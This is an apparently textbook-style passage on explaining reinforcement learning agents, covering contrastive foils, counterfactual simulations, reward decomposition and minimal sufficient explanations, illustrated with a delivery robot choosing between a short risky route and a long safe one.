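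An engineer can learn something about an agent from its value function alone by testing the function on altered states. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this for an agent in a survival game that rewards a limited number of achievements. Adding an item to the agent's inventory lowered the predicted value, which suggests that the network used the inventory to track rewards already collected. After the agent found a diamond, few rewards remained and the predicted value fell to about zero. Dying would then forfeit almost no expected reward, and the agent took actions that killed it. A penalty of 2 for death stopped this and significantly improved the agent's results on the two hardest tasks, one of which was finding the diamond.

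## Choosing an alternative and comparing what would have followed

A forecast for the long route shows the person at the door what to expect. To see why the robot didn't take the short route, they need a forecast for that one too. The difference between the two forecasts is the explanation. Before a program can compute that difference, somebody has to decide which alternative to compare against, called the foil, and how long the agent follows it. Both decisions can change the answer, even when every forecast is accurate.

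### Which alternative to compare

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) uses a barn fire to show why the foil matters. Saying that the barn burned because it contained oxygen is true but useless, since the neighbours' barns also contained oxygen and did not burn. A lit cigarette in the hay is a better explanation. This follows the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an explanation should cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil.

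The robot's reasons depend on the foil in the same way. It takes the long route rather than the short one because the long one is safer. But suppose the robot could also stay at the fork for a reward of 0. The long route is more dangerous than staying, and the robot would take it because a 90% chance of a delivery outweighs a 10% chance of a crash.

The simplest way to find a foil is to ask the user for one. If the user doesn't name one, a program can use the runner-up, the action with the second-highest value. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, do this because they assume that the runner-up is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. Their program can also use the worst action or one that the user selects. The runner-up is a poor foil when an agent has many similar actions.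 For an agent driving a car, the runner-up may be the same turn with the wheel one degree further round, so the two outcomes will look alike. The worst action is a poor foil because nearly any choice looks sensible next to it.

A foil can also come from context. "Why is it taking so long?" implies a faster route, while "Why did it risk my parcel?" implies a safer one. People pick up such cues easily, but a program may infer the wrong foil and give a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. An interface that infers the foil should therefore display it so that the user can correct it.

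### How long the alternative lasts

The robot's action values of 3 and 1 are each for a single action, so comparing them already assumes that the alternative lasts for only one action. This assumption makes no difference on a single trip.

It does make a difference over a week of ten deliveries. Suppose someone puts the robot back on its wheels after each crash, and a customer asks why it doesn't take the short route. The customer might mean today's trip or all ten.

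| Plan for ten deliveries | Expected crashes | Chance of at least one crash | Steps | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route every time | 1 | 65% | 30 | 30 |
| Short route once, then long | 1.1 | 69% | 28 | 28 |
| Short route every time | 2 | 89% | 10 | 10 |

Over the whole week, the short route doubles the expected number of crashes, but a customer who sees only the comparison for a single trip will conclude that the choice hardly matters.

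The foil can also be a different policy. If the designer had set the crash penalty at 5 instead of 30, the short route would have a value of 6 and the long one 5.5. A robot trained with that penalty would take the short route and probably take more risks at other junctions. Comparing the two robots explains the designer's priorities, but it is an indirect way to explain one turn.

Foils that last only one action can lead to almost the same future as the agent's own choice. Amitai and colleagues found this when they were selecting moments to show users and first tried those where the agent's best action had a much higher value than the alternative. After the one forced deviation, the agent usually went straight back to its original path. This makes sense, because an agent that loses a lot by deviating has a lot to gain by returning. Amitai and colleagues note that the effect depends on the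 task, since some deviations can't be undone, and they suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

A longer foil takes the agent further from familiar situations. Ruggeri and colleagues found that their forecasting errors were largest for actions the policy rejects, and a long foil may consist entirely of such actions.

### Turning a question into a foil policy

Users don't always ask about a fixed number of steps. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that crosses a grid containing a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Someone has to turn that question into a rule that a program can run, and newer systems use language models to do this.

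Once the program has the rule, it makes the user's actions more attractive to the agent without forcing the agent to take them:

Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Q_t is the learned action value, Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's question, and Q_f is the value that the foil policy uses. The robot takes the short route only if the bonus for that route is larger than 2. With a bonus of 2.2, for example, the short route has a value of 3.2 and the long route has a value of 3.

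The program learns the bonus by simulating the user's actions and rewarding them. It multiplies each reward by a weight that shrinks with distance:

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

Here d is the distance between the simulated state and the state the user asked about. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. A larger σ makes the foil last longer. The setting ε determines how strongly the agent prefers the user's actions, and a separate discount factor determines how far into the future the bonus is counted. If the discount factor is 0, the agent does what the user described for as long as it stays nearby. If the factor is close to 1, the agent may do something else for a while to follow the user's rule more often later.

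The published reward formula appears to contain a sign error. It subtracts the reward for the agent's action from the reward for the user's action, so it gives a penalty instead of a bonus whenever the user's action earns less.

This approach has the advantage that the agent's usual decision rule still produces the simulated behaviour. However, the foil is a compromise between the user's plan and the agent's, and it depends on settings that the user never sees. An explanation should therefore show the path that the foil policy actually took.

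The consequences also have to be described in terms the user understands. Van der Waa and colleagues propose training classifiers to recognise concepts such as "next to a forest" and outcomes such as "in a trap". The program simulates the most probable path under each policy and translates both paths into lists of these concepts and outcomes. It then reports whatever is on the learned policy's list but not on the foil's.

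This subtraction fails at the fork because the most probable trip ends at the door by either route, so "arrives" cancels out and "crashes" is on neither list. Keeping all possible paths, an option van der Waa and colleagues mention, would put "crashes" on both lists, so it would cancel out too. The program needs to subtract probabilities instead of lists. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) comes closer to this. The agent in that paper bases its action values on forecasts of features that people chose, and it explains a preference by comparing the forecasts. For the robot, the difference would be 0.1 more arrivals, 0.1 fewer crashes and two more steps.

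In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. People tended to favour explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers acknowledge that the best single action was mostly obvious in such a simple grid, which made explanations of single actions seem trivial. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), found that participants often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, and that the complete ones were never worse when they were reasonably short. At the fork, a complete comparison takes only six numbers, so there is little reason to leave any out. A contrastive explanation is more useful when the full forecast is too long to read.

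### Watching both futures

Video explanations avoid the need for a vocabulary. COViz, a method by Amitai and colleagues, shows what an agent did together with what it would have done after a different action. In their demonstration on a simulated highway, the program saves the simulator's state at each moment of a drive, forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its own policy. It records the next seven states, restores the saved state and continues the original drive. In the video, a red rectangle starts around the agent's car and moves away from it to show where the alternative would have led.

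Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the video doesn't directly explain why the agent acts as it does. Viewers have to infer what the agent prefers, and in the user studies they did so best when they also saw a comparison by type of reward.

Chance is a bigger problem for this kind of comparison. Suppose an engineer independently simulates one trip along each of the robot's routes and shows the two clips to the person at the door.

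| Result of the two trips | Share of pairs | Reward, long route | Reward, short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 72% | 7 | 9 |
| Only the long route arrives | 18% | 7 | −31 |
| Only the short route arrives | 8% | −33 | 9 |
| Neither arrives | 2% | −33 | −31 |

The short route earns more in 82% of pairs. The long route is better on average only because it earns 38 points more in the other 18%, where the robot arrives only by the long route. A single pair of clips therefore usually makes the robot's choice of the long route look like a mistake, and rarely shows the reason for it.

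Comparing more pairs makes the estimate more reliable, but only slowly. The average difference is 2 points and the standard deviation of the difference is 20, so it would take about 400 pairs for the average to be twice its standard error. That is too many for a person to watch, but a program can count their results and show one pair as an illustration, labelled with how often its result occurs.

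Choosing the most dramatic clips can make matters worse. To pick four moments for a summary, Amitai and colleagues rank them by

|V(end of actual path) − V(end of alternative path)|

where V is the value that the agent assigns to a state. This finds moments when the choice made a large difference, but it ignores which path came out ahead. If an engineer ranked the robot's pairs by their difference in reward, those in which only the short route arrives would come first, with a difference of 42. A viewer who saw the top four from a large sample would see the robot's chosen route crash every time.

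### Which rewards lie along each path

Another way to compare two futures is to ask which sources of reward matter more in each. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, let the user name an alternative action or a whole sequence. A simulator runs the agent's path and the user's path, with the agent following its own policy once the user's actions run out. The program then compares the paths using *influence predictors*, extra models that it trains alongside the agent, one for each source of reward:

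U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so U_c measures how strongly a source affects a state, whether the effect is good or bad. With no discounting, the robot's crash predictor would give 6 for the short route and 3 for the long one, and its arrival predictor would give 8 and 9.

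For a complete path, the program averages each predictor over the path's states and reports the sources that differ. One explanation begins, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs". A user can act on that, for example by blocking off the stairs, but wouldn't know what to do from two action values alone.

The explanation can still exaggerate the danger. Because of the "max" in the formula, each predictor is calculated as if the agent were pursuing that predictor's source as well as possible, even when the source is a penalty. If an agent always walks safely past the top of the stairs, the predictor for stairs will still be high, because the agent could easily have fallen. The number measures how close the danger is, not how likely the agent is to meet it. These are equivalent at the fork, because the robot has no further choices, but they differ in most tasks.

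The predictors also don't fully match the agent. In a simple grid, Alabdulkarim and colleagues scored each action by adding up the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones. The agent took the highest-scoring action in 72% of cases, or 76% when they trained a classifier to combine the influences. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was strong.

They also tested a harder task, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and builds tools to mine a diamond. This task needed 15 predictors, so the explanations mention only the strongest influences during an action and the five steps after it. The influence of each achievement rose until the agent completed it and then dropped, showing the order in which the agent pursued its goals. The combined predictors came within about 3% of the agent's values on nine test runs. That is a good match, but two actions can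 differ in value by less than 3%, so ranking actions by the combined predictors might not give the agent's choices.

### Best, worst and most probable cases

A program can also keep the agent's policy fixed and vary the chance events in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, 2023) summarises the future with a best-case, a worst-case and a most probable scenario. All three follow the agent's own policy, so the paper does not present this as a contrastive method, but an engineer could produce the same summary for a foil.

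Saulières and colleagues prove that finding the exact scenarios is W[1]-hard, so the search is expected to become impractical as the scenarios get longer. They approximate the extreme scenarios by treating the environment as another agent. One version of the environment learns to help the original agent and another learns to harm it, and each then plays out a scenario.

Saulières and colleagues tested their best-case and worst-case scenarios on a frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice where the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. They compared the scenarios with 10,000 random runs from each starting point. On a 16-cell grid, no random run was better than the best case or worse than the worst. On a 64-cell grid, an average of 18% of runs were better than the supposed best case and 17% were worse than the worst. These failures came mainly from parts of the grid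 the agent had rarely explored. On another grid, where a good policy could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing because it could not make the agent fall. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that the policy was good.

The scenarios have a different problem when someone uses them to compare actions, as the robot's routes show.

| Scenario | Short route | Long route |
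|---|---|---|
| Best case | arrives, 9 | arrives, 7 |
| Most probable | arrives, 9 | arrives, 7 |
| Worst case | crashes, −31 | crashes, −33 |
| Average of all trips | 1 | 3 |

The short route is better in all three scenarios but worse on average. The robot made its choice only because of how often each result occurs, which the scenarios leave out.

Saulières and colleagues let the user exclude unlikely events, but this can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Their rule removes any event whose probability is less than a fraction α of the most probable event's. A crash is 0.11 times as likely as an arrival on the long route and 0.25 times as likely on the short one. If α is 0.2, the rule removes the crash from the long route only. The worst cases are then 7 for the long route and −31 for the short one, so the long route looks perfectly safe. Anyone who shows such scenarios should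 include the probability of each.

### What earlier behaviour would have changed the choice

A user may want the robot to choose the short route without being forced to. The program then has to find a sequence of earlier actions that raises the chance of success on that route above 0.85.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for such sequences. Earlier methods looked for a similar state in which the agent would act differently, without checking whether the agent could get there. RACCER starts from the current state and builds a tree of possible actions. It looks for a state in which the agent would choose the action that the user asked about, and it judges each path by three measures:

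- *reachability*, the number of actions on the path
- *fidelity*, how likely the agent is to take those actions under its own policy
- *stochastic certainty*, how often the agent still chooses the requested action at the end, given the chance events along the way

Suppose the robot could clear a box from the short corridor in four steps, so the path has a length of 4. The path's fidelity would be poor if the robot rarely moves boxes, and its certainty would be 0.7 if somebody put the box back in three runs out of ten.

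Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on a grid where an agent needs a clear line of fire to shoot a dragon and felled trees can grow back. RACCER found an answer for 75% of requests, and the agent chose the requested action in all of those answers. Another method, which generates altered states with a neural network, answered every request, but the agent chose the requested action in only 58% of its answers. Of RACCER's 123 failures, 80 involved an action that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation, so finding no answer was the correct result.

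RACCER searches forward from the present to find what could lead to a different choice later. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adds a version called RACCER-Rewind to find what earlier behaviour would have changed the choice. It returns to a state several steps before the decision, tries other actions from there and checks whether the agent ends up choosing differently.

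The tests used a simulated bike-sharing network in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. RACCER-Rewind found an answer for 99 of the 100 decisions tested, and every answer was physically possible. Only 82% of the neural-network method's answers were plausible, and it sometimes put more bikes at a station than the station could hold. RACCER-Rewind took about 71 seconds per answer, compared with 35 seconds for a similar search that looks forward and 191 seconds for the original tree search.

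The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action. An action in this task includes the number of bikes to move, so moving six bikes instead of seven would count as a change. The altered states also differed from the originals in 59% of their 38 features on average, which makes it hard to tell which differences mattered. They did not run a user study. The method addresses the right question, but a useful test would involve choosing a particular alternative action and looking for the smallest earlier change that leads to it.

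Related research looks for past actions that would have prevented a failure, such as a crash, rather than actions that would have changed a choice. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses this approach to explain what went wrong in a particular episode.

### When a single action leaves nothing to explain

All these comparisons begin with a single decision, but some faults can't be seen by looking at a single decision. Rachum and colleagues describe a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice. They argue that at the level of the action "there is nothing to explain", because the fault is how often the system plays the song.

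They propose to make such patterns measurable. A *behaviour measure* is any function that assigns a number to a policy:

m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. To measure tailgating, for example, an engineer could collect situations with another car close ahead and average the agent's probability of not slowing down. For the delivery robot, the measure could be the probability of taking the long route, averaged over 200 recorded visits to the fork. Asking why the robot nearly always avoids that corridor then means asking why this number is so high.

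The measure can include a foil. One version subtracts the alternative action's probability from the chosen action's probability in the same situation. Another keeps the action the same and uses a different situation as the foil, for example by subtracting the probability of going the long way when the floor is dry from the probability when it is wet.

The recommender example is convincing for policies that choose partly at random, since a single choice is little evidence of how often the agent makes it. The definition is very loose. Rachum and colleagues want a behaviour to consist of actions, recur across episodes, come in degrees and be limited to certain situations, but a function that gives every policy the same number also fits the definition. These properties therefore depend on choosing a sensible function.

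The measure also excludes consequences by design. It depends only on how likely the agent is to take certain actions, so a program can calculate it without running a simulation and can work out how changes to the policy's parameters would affect it. But a high probability of taking the long route doesn't show what that route leads to, so an engineer would still have to forecast and compare the outcomes.

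Rachum and colleagues pose this as a problem for others to solve and do not implement a method that explains a behaviour. They describe how three existing methods could be adapted, including one that would identify the training experiences that strengthened the behaviour. They also build a measure of collision-prone driving from six hand-picked situations and track it during training.

Choosing the situations is the hardest part. One agent may start overtaking when it is 20 metres behind a car, and a second agent at 10 metres. A measure based only on the 20-metre situation would wrongly suggest that the second agent seldom overtakes. Overtaking also involves several actions at different times, so a good measure would have to combine the probabilities of changing lanes, speeding up and moving back.

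## Splitting the reward to show the trade-off

At the fork, the long route is forecast to have 0.1 more arrivals, 0.1 fewer crashes and two more steps than the short one. The person at the door can accept all three numbers and still wonder why a tenth of a crash matters more than two steps. It does because the designer set the reward at −30 for a crash and −1 for a step. *Reward decomposition* keeps these terms separate during training, so an explanation can show which of them decided the choice.

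### One action value for each kind of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a reward that is a sum of named types:

R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a)

The agent learns a separate action value Q_c(s,a) for each type c, which counts only rewards of that type. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the parts add up to the ordinary action value:

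Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. For the robot, the parts are as follows.

| Reward type | Short route | Long route | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Crash | −6 | −3 | +3 |
| Time | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | +2 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column, without its total, a *reward difference explanation*:

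Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. Every part is measured in points of reward, so the person at the door can compare the reasons. The long route gains 3 points by avoiding crashes and loses 2 by taking longer. Ruggeri and colleagues instead split outcomes by time step, which shows when they will happen but not which kind of reward matters most.

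### Why the parts must describe the same future

The parts add up correctly only if they all forecast the same behaviour. In the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017 to speed up learning, they don't. HRA moves each part towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Each part therefore assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that part alone.

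Suppose the robot is one move away from the fork, and that this move carries no penalty. The arrival part is worth 9 and the crash part −3, both calculated as if the robot will take the long route. The time part is worth −1, calculated as if it will take the short route. The sum is 5, although neither route is worth more than 3. If the robot could instead hand the parcel to a colleague for a guaranteed reward of 4, it would wrongly turn this down and drive to the fork.

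Juozapaitis and colleagues correct this by choosing one next action for all the parts:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′)

They then move each part towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺). In the example, a⁺ is the long route, so the parts are 9, −3 and −3 and the total is 3. They prove that these updates converge to the correct parts for the optimal policy if the values fit in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But if two actions tie for best, their parts can differ even though their totals match, so there may be no single correct set.

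Another older algorithm, decomposed SARSA, updates all the parts using the action the agent takes next. Its parts are consistent, but they include the effects of the random moves the agent makes while exploring, so they describe an agent that performs worse than the one people will use. Less exploration wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent needs to try the rejected actions to learn accurate values for them.

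Juozapaitis and colleagues compared neural-network versions of the three algorithms on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the correct parts. Both consistent algorithms learned the optimal policy and had almost no error in their parts. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its parts showed that this happened because taking the treasure would end the episode, while the estimate for any other move included both rewards. The gold part was calculated as if the agent would go on to fetch the gold, and the treasure part as if it would take the treasure, so the agent always overestimated the value of walking into the wall.

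Researchers have continued to use HRA for explanations. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained their agents with it and showed people the parts as bar charts. The bars show the numbers the agent used to choose its action, but they may not accurately predict the rewards its behaviour will bring. An engineer can still use them to look for the cause of a strange choice, but a customer will read them as a forecast, and the parts need the consistent update to serve as one.

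### The shortest sufficient reason

Three differences are easy to read, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that an agent for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten types of reward. They therefore adapt the *minimal sufficient explanation* of Khan, Poupart and Black to the parts of a split reward.

The total disadvantage of the chosen action, d, is the sum of the sizes of all the reasons against it. The positive half of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of reasons for the action whose sum is greater than d. A program can find this set by adding the reasons from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d.

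The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why all the reasons in MSX⁺ are necessary. Let

v = (sum of the reasons in MSX⁺) − (smallest reason in MSX⁺)

The value v is the advantage that would remain without the smallest of those reasons. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of reasons against the action whose total size exceeds v.

For the robot, d is 2, the loss of time. The crash difference of 3 is greater than 2, but the arrival difference of 1 is not, so MSX⁺ contains only the crash term. Removing that term would leave v = 0, and the loss of time is greater than 0, so MSX⁻ contains the time term. This means the robot took the long route to have fewer crashes, even though that route takes more time.

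The method also explains the case that the chance of success could not. If each step carries a penalty of 3, the robot takes the short route, and the differences in favour of that route are −1 for arrival, −3 for crashes and +6 for time. The time term outweighs the total disadvantage of 4. The explanation is now that the short route takes less time but leads to more crashes.

Khan and colleagues assumed the lowest possible reward for every omitted item. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's own estimates for the reasons against an action, so their version usually needs fewer reasons in favour. It has a small flaw when every difference is positive. The paper describes both halves as empty in that case, but its formula requires a sum strictly greater than zero, so it would keep one reason.

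### Finding faults in an agent

Juozapaitis and colleagues also split the reward in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. Besides rewards for landing and penalties for crashing and using fuel, it has *shaping rewards*, which designers add as hints to speed up learning. These reward the craft for staying upright, slowing down, approaching the pad and touching the ground with its legs. The researchers were surprised to find that the shaping rewards almost entirely explained the choices of agents that landed well. Even near the pad, an agent fired its main engine because of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty hardly mattered.

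This result may understate how much the agent's policy depends on avoiding crashes. The alternative lasts for only one action, so a skilled agent can usually recover from it. The small crash difference shows only that this one action had little effect on the risk of a crash.

The parts also exposed an error in training. The HRA agent predicted large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network's parameters. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. The total action value would probably have hidden the mistake, since a total can correctly be positive.

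In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues made this kind of debugging their main purpose. They adapted soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions such as engine thrust. It trains two networks to estimate action values and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating them. Taking the lower estimate separately for each part of the reward worked badly, so they took all the parts from whichever network had the lower total. They also adjusted the training steps so that learning one part interfered less with the others. With both changes, the agents did slightly better overall than ordinary soft actor-critic on eight tasks.

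They also wanted to know how much each part affects the agent's choice. The size of a part is a poor guide, because a large reward that the agent will receive whatever it does has no effect on its decision. Their *influence* measure is

I_i = λ‖∇Q(s,a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s,a)‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total without part i. The gradient ∇ shows how the agent would adjust its action to increase the value, and λ is the size of the adjustment. A part has high influence if removing it would change that adjustment a lot.

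The robot has only two actions, so the equivalent test is to remove one part and see whether the robot's choice changes. Without the crash part, the short route is worth 7 and the long route 6, so the robot switches to the short route. It still takes the long route without the arrival part (−7 for short, −6 for long) and without the time part (2 for short, 6 for long). Arrival is the largest part on both routes, but only removing the crash part changes the robot's choice.

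MacGlashan and colleagues give three examples of how the parts can guide repairs:

- In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward was wrong after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before paying the reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving improved the predictions.
- Some agents predicted positive values for crashing. Forcing this part to stay negative made the predictions easier to interpret, though it didn't improve the agents' performance.
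- A two-legged robot on an obstacle course learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. Raising the weight of the penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1 helped the robot make progress sooner.

These are illustrations on well-known tasks, which the agents eventually learned without repairs. Still, they show that the parts of the reward can point an engineer to a specific fault that a single low score would not identify.

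Because the robot makes only one decision, engineers can use the parts to predict what a different reward would do. With a crash penalty of 5, the robot's crash parts shrink to −1 and −0.5, which correctly gives totals of 6 and 5.5. In a longer task, a retrained agent would also change its later decisions, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the old parts don't show what to expect from it.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It values the actions of all 22 players in 95 Japanese league matches by multiplying predicted tactical features by weights. An analyst can change the weights to see how the recorded play would score under other priorities. But the predictions come from what those players did, so they don't show how a team coached to follow the new priorities would play.

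### When the only reward is for winning

Many games give a reward only at the end, for a win. That reward has just one part, and its action value is the same single number that needed explaining. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the agent's predictions instead of its reward. A network, C, computes the action value from the agent's forecasts of features that people chose:

Q(s,a) = C(F₁(s,a), …, Fₙ(s,a))

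Each F is the expected future total of one feature, such as damage to a base. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are rewards and C adds them up.

The agent's preference for action a over action b is then a sum of contributions:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = Σᵢ θᵢ × [Fᵢ(s,a) − Fᵢ(s,b)]

The weight θᵢ measures how strongly feature i affects the value. If C is not a weighted sum, this effect can vary, so the program moves in small steps from the forecasts for b to the forecasts for a and averages the effect along the way. For the robot, the weights are always 10 per arrival, −30 per crash and −1 per step, so the contributions are again +1, +3 and −2. A program can shorten this list with the same minimal sufficient explanation.

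Lin and colleagues tested this on a two-player strategy game they built in StarCraft II. Players buy buildings that produce soldiers in two lanes, and the only reward is for winning. The agent used 17 features, mostly forecasts of damage to each base, and won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with.

The agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent after barely defending its bottom base, although it had enough money for a stronger defense. The explanation showed that it expected to do a lot of damage in the top lane and was saving money for that attack. It had never lost to a bottom-lane attack in training, so training it against more varied opponents might help.

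Lin and colleagues call such explanations "sound" because the contributions add up exactly to the preference. This makes them stronger than explanations that compare forecasts the agent may never have used. The forecasts can still be wrong, and the agent in the lost game chose badly because one of its forecasts was too optimistic.

The approach also requires people to choose the features before training. Lin and colleagues argue that this is often worth the effort, since many applications already have meaningful features and the usual alternative is a shaded image that each viewer interprets differently. The approach takes more work when an agent already exists, because it requires training a new one.

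### Comparing whole policies

A customer may care less about one turn than about whether the robot's whole plan suits them. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) explain the plan of an indoor delivery robot that tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. They compare the plan with *Pareto-optimal* alternatives, which are plans that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

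For each objective, their program looks for a plan that does better on that objective by at least a chosen amount while keeping the other costs as low as possible. It then fills in a template that states what the alternative would gain and lose, and that the gain is not worth the loss. For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes faster because it would cause 0.4 more collisions on average. If no plan can improve an objective, the program reports that the robot already has the best possible value for it.

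This has two advantages over splitting a single action value. The numbers are in minutes and collisions, which people can judge by their own standards, and every alternative is a plan that someone with different priorities might reasonably want. But the program needs a complete model of the building, and someone has to decide how large an improvement must be before the program shows it.

In an experiment with 99 people, each participant received a list of prices for time, collisions and intrusion and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, but only half saw the alternatives. The paper reports that explanations made people 3.8 times more likely to be right, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. According to the fitted model, a typical participant's chance of being right rose from about 68% to 89%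 when the robot shared their priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it didn't. The gain was larger when priorities differed, which is when people most need to notice a problem.

Sukkerd and colleagues calculate their alternatives from a model. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) study a trained agent to find which of its behaviours produce the trade-off. They record the agent's runs, cut them into segments of 20 steps and group similar segments. They then train one imitator on all the segments and others on subsets, each leaving out one group.

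In one test, a simulated two-legged runner gave equal weight to speed and saving energy. Leaving out one group raised the imitator's speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered its energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813. Images of that group showed small, slow hops, which is consistent with the agent using them to save energy. The paper's discussion reverses the two effects, but its results and images agree with each other.

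The evidence is indirect because it comes from imitators. Imitation alone lowered the speed score by about 10% from the original agent's 1,975, so smaller changes may not reflect the original agent at all. Rajapakse and colleagues also have to train another imitator for every group. For a robot with a known map, comparing plans takes less work and is easier to check.

### Who names the parts

How much a split reward explains depends on how the designer divides and names its parts. Suppose the robot's designer gives a reward of 40 for an arrival, and subtracts 30 for every trip and 1 for each step. Before the step penalty, a trip that arrives still earns 10 and a crash still earns −30. Every possible trip therefore earns the same total as before, and the robot learns the same policy. But the differences are now +4 for arrival, 0 for the trip penalty and −2 for time, so the shortest sufficient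 reason becomes "more arrivals, despite the extra time", which doesn't mention crashes.

Both explanations are correct, since arriving more often and crashing less often are the same thing at this fork. But they could give a customer very different impressions of the danger, so an engineer should choose the parts of the reward with the listener in mind, not just copy them from the code.

The reward code is often a good starting point for the split. All eight tasks that MacGlashan and colleagues used already had a reward made of separate terms, which the researchers only had to expose. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to do this. After training, the model reads the reward code and rewrites it to return named parts. A simulator then adds up each part over the future, so the agent needs no retraining. The demonstration used one system of four water tanks, whose reward had obvious terms for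 two water levels and for abrupt changes to the pumps. Because *TalkToAgent* simulates only the most probable future, it would calculate a crash part of zero for both of the robot's routes.

Sometimes there is no readable reward code. Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network trained to score answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model's scoring rules in ordinary language and uses rewritten answers to test which rules affect the score. The researchers also used the rules to find biases and create training data that made the reward model more robust. The rules could suggest names for the parts of the reward, but splitting an action value would also require numbers for those parts that add up to the score.

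Another approach is to learn the parts. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) notes that any task's reward can be split in endless ways, many of them uninteresting, and proposes looking for parts that each offer some reward and can be obtained separately. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version of this rule in which a policy that pursues one part should collect little of the others. This suits a task with several separate prizes. The robot's split would probably fail the test, because the best way to arrive is also the best way to avoid a crash. People can have two distinct reasons for the same action, so independence is a questionable test of a good explanation.

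### What a part leaves out

Even a well-named part doesn't show what its value depends on. The robot's crash part is −6 on the short route, but that number would be the same whether the danger came from a wet floor, a sharp corner or people opening doors.

In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) learn a mask for each part of the reward. The mask keeps only the areas of the image needed to predict that part. In one version, the program is given only the total reward. It learns several predictions that add up to the total, while extra training terms keep the masks small and reduce their overlap. People then look at what each mask covers and name the part. In Ms Pac-Man, the three masks covered ghosts, energy pills and dots.

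Lu and colleagues checked the masks by measuring how often the agent would make the same decision from the masked image as from the full one. The decisions matched 85% of the time in the game Gopher but only 66% in Ms Pac-Man. Removing the terms that keep the masks small and separate raised the Ms Pac-Man figure to 88%, so the more readable masks preserved the agent's decisions less often. The rewards in Ms Pac-Man are also hard to separate, because the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill.

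A mask could show the robot's engineer that the crash part depends on the wet patch. The engineer would still not know whether the water makes the wheels slip or makes the robot brake too late, and the two problems need different repairs.

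## Tracing the causal chain from action to goal

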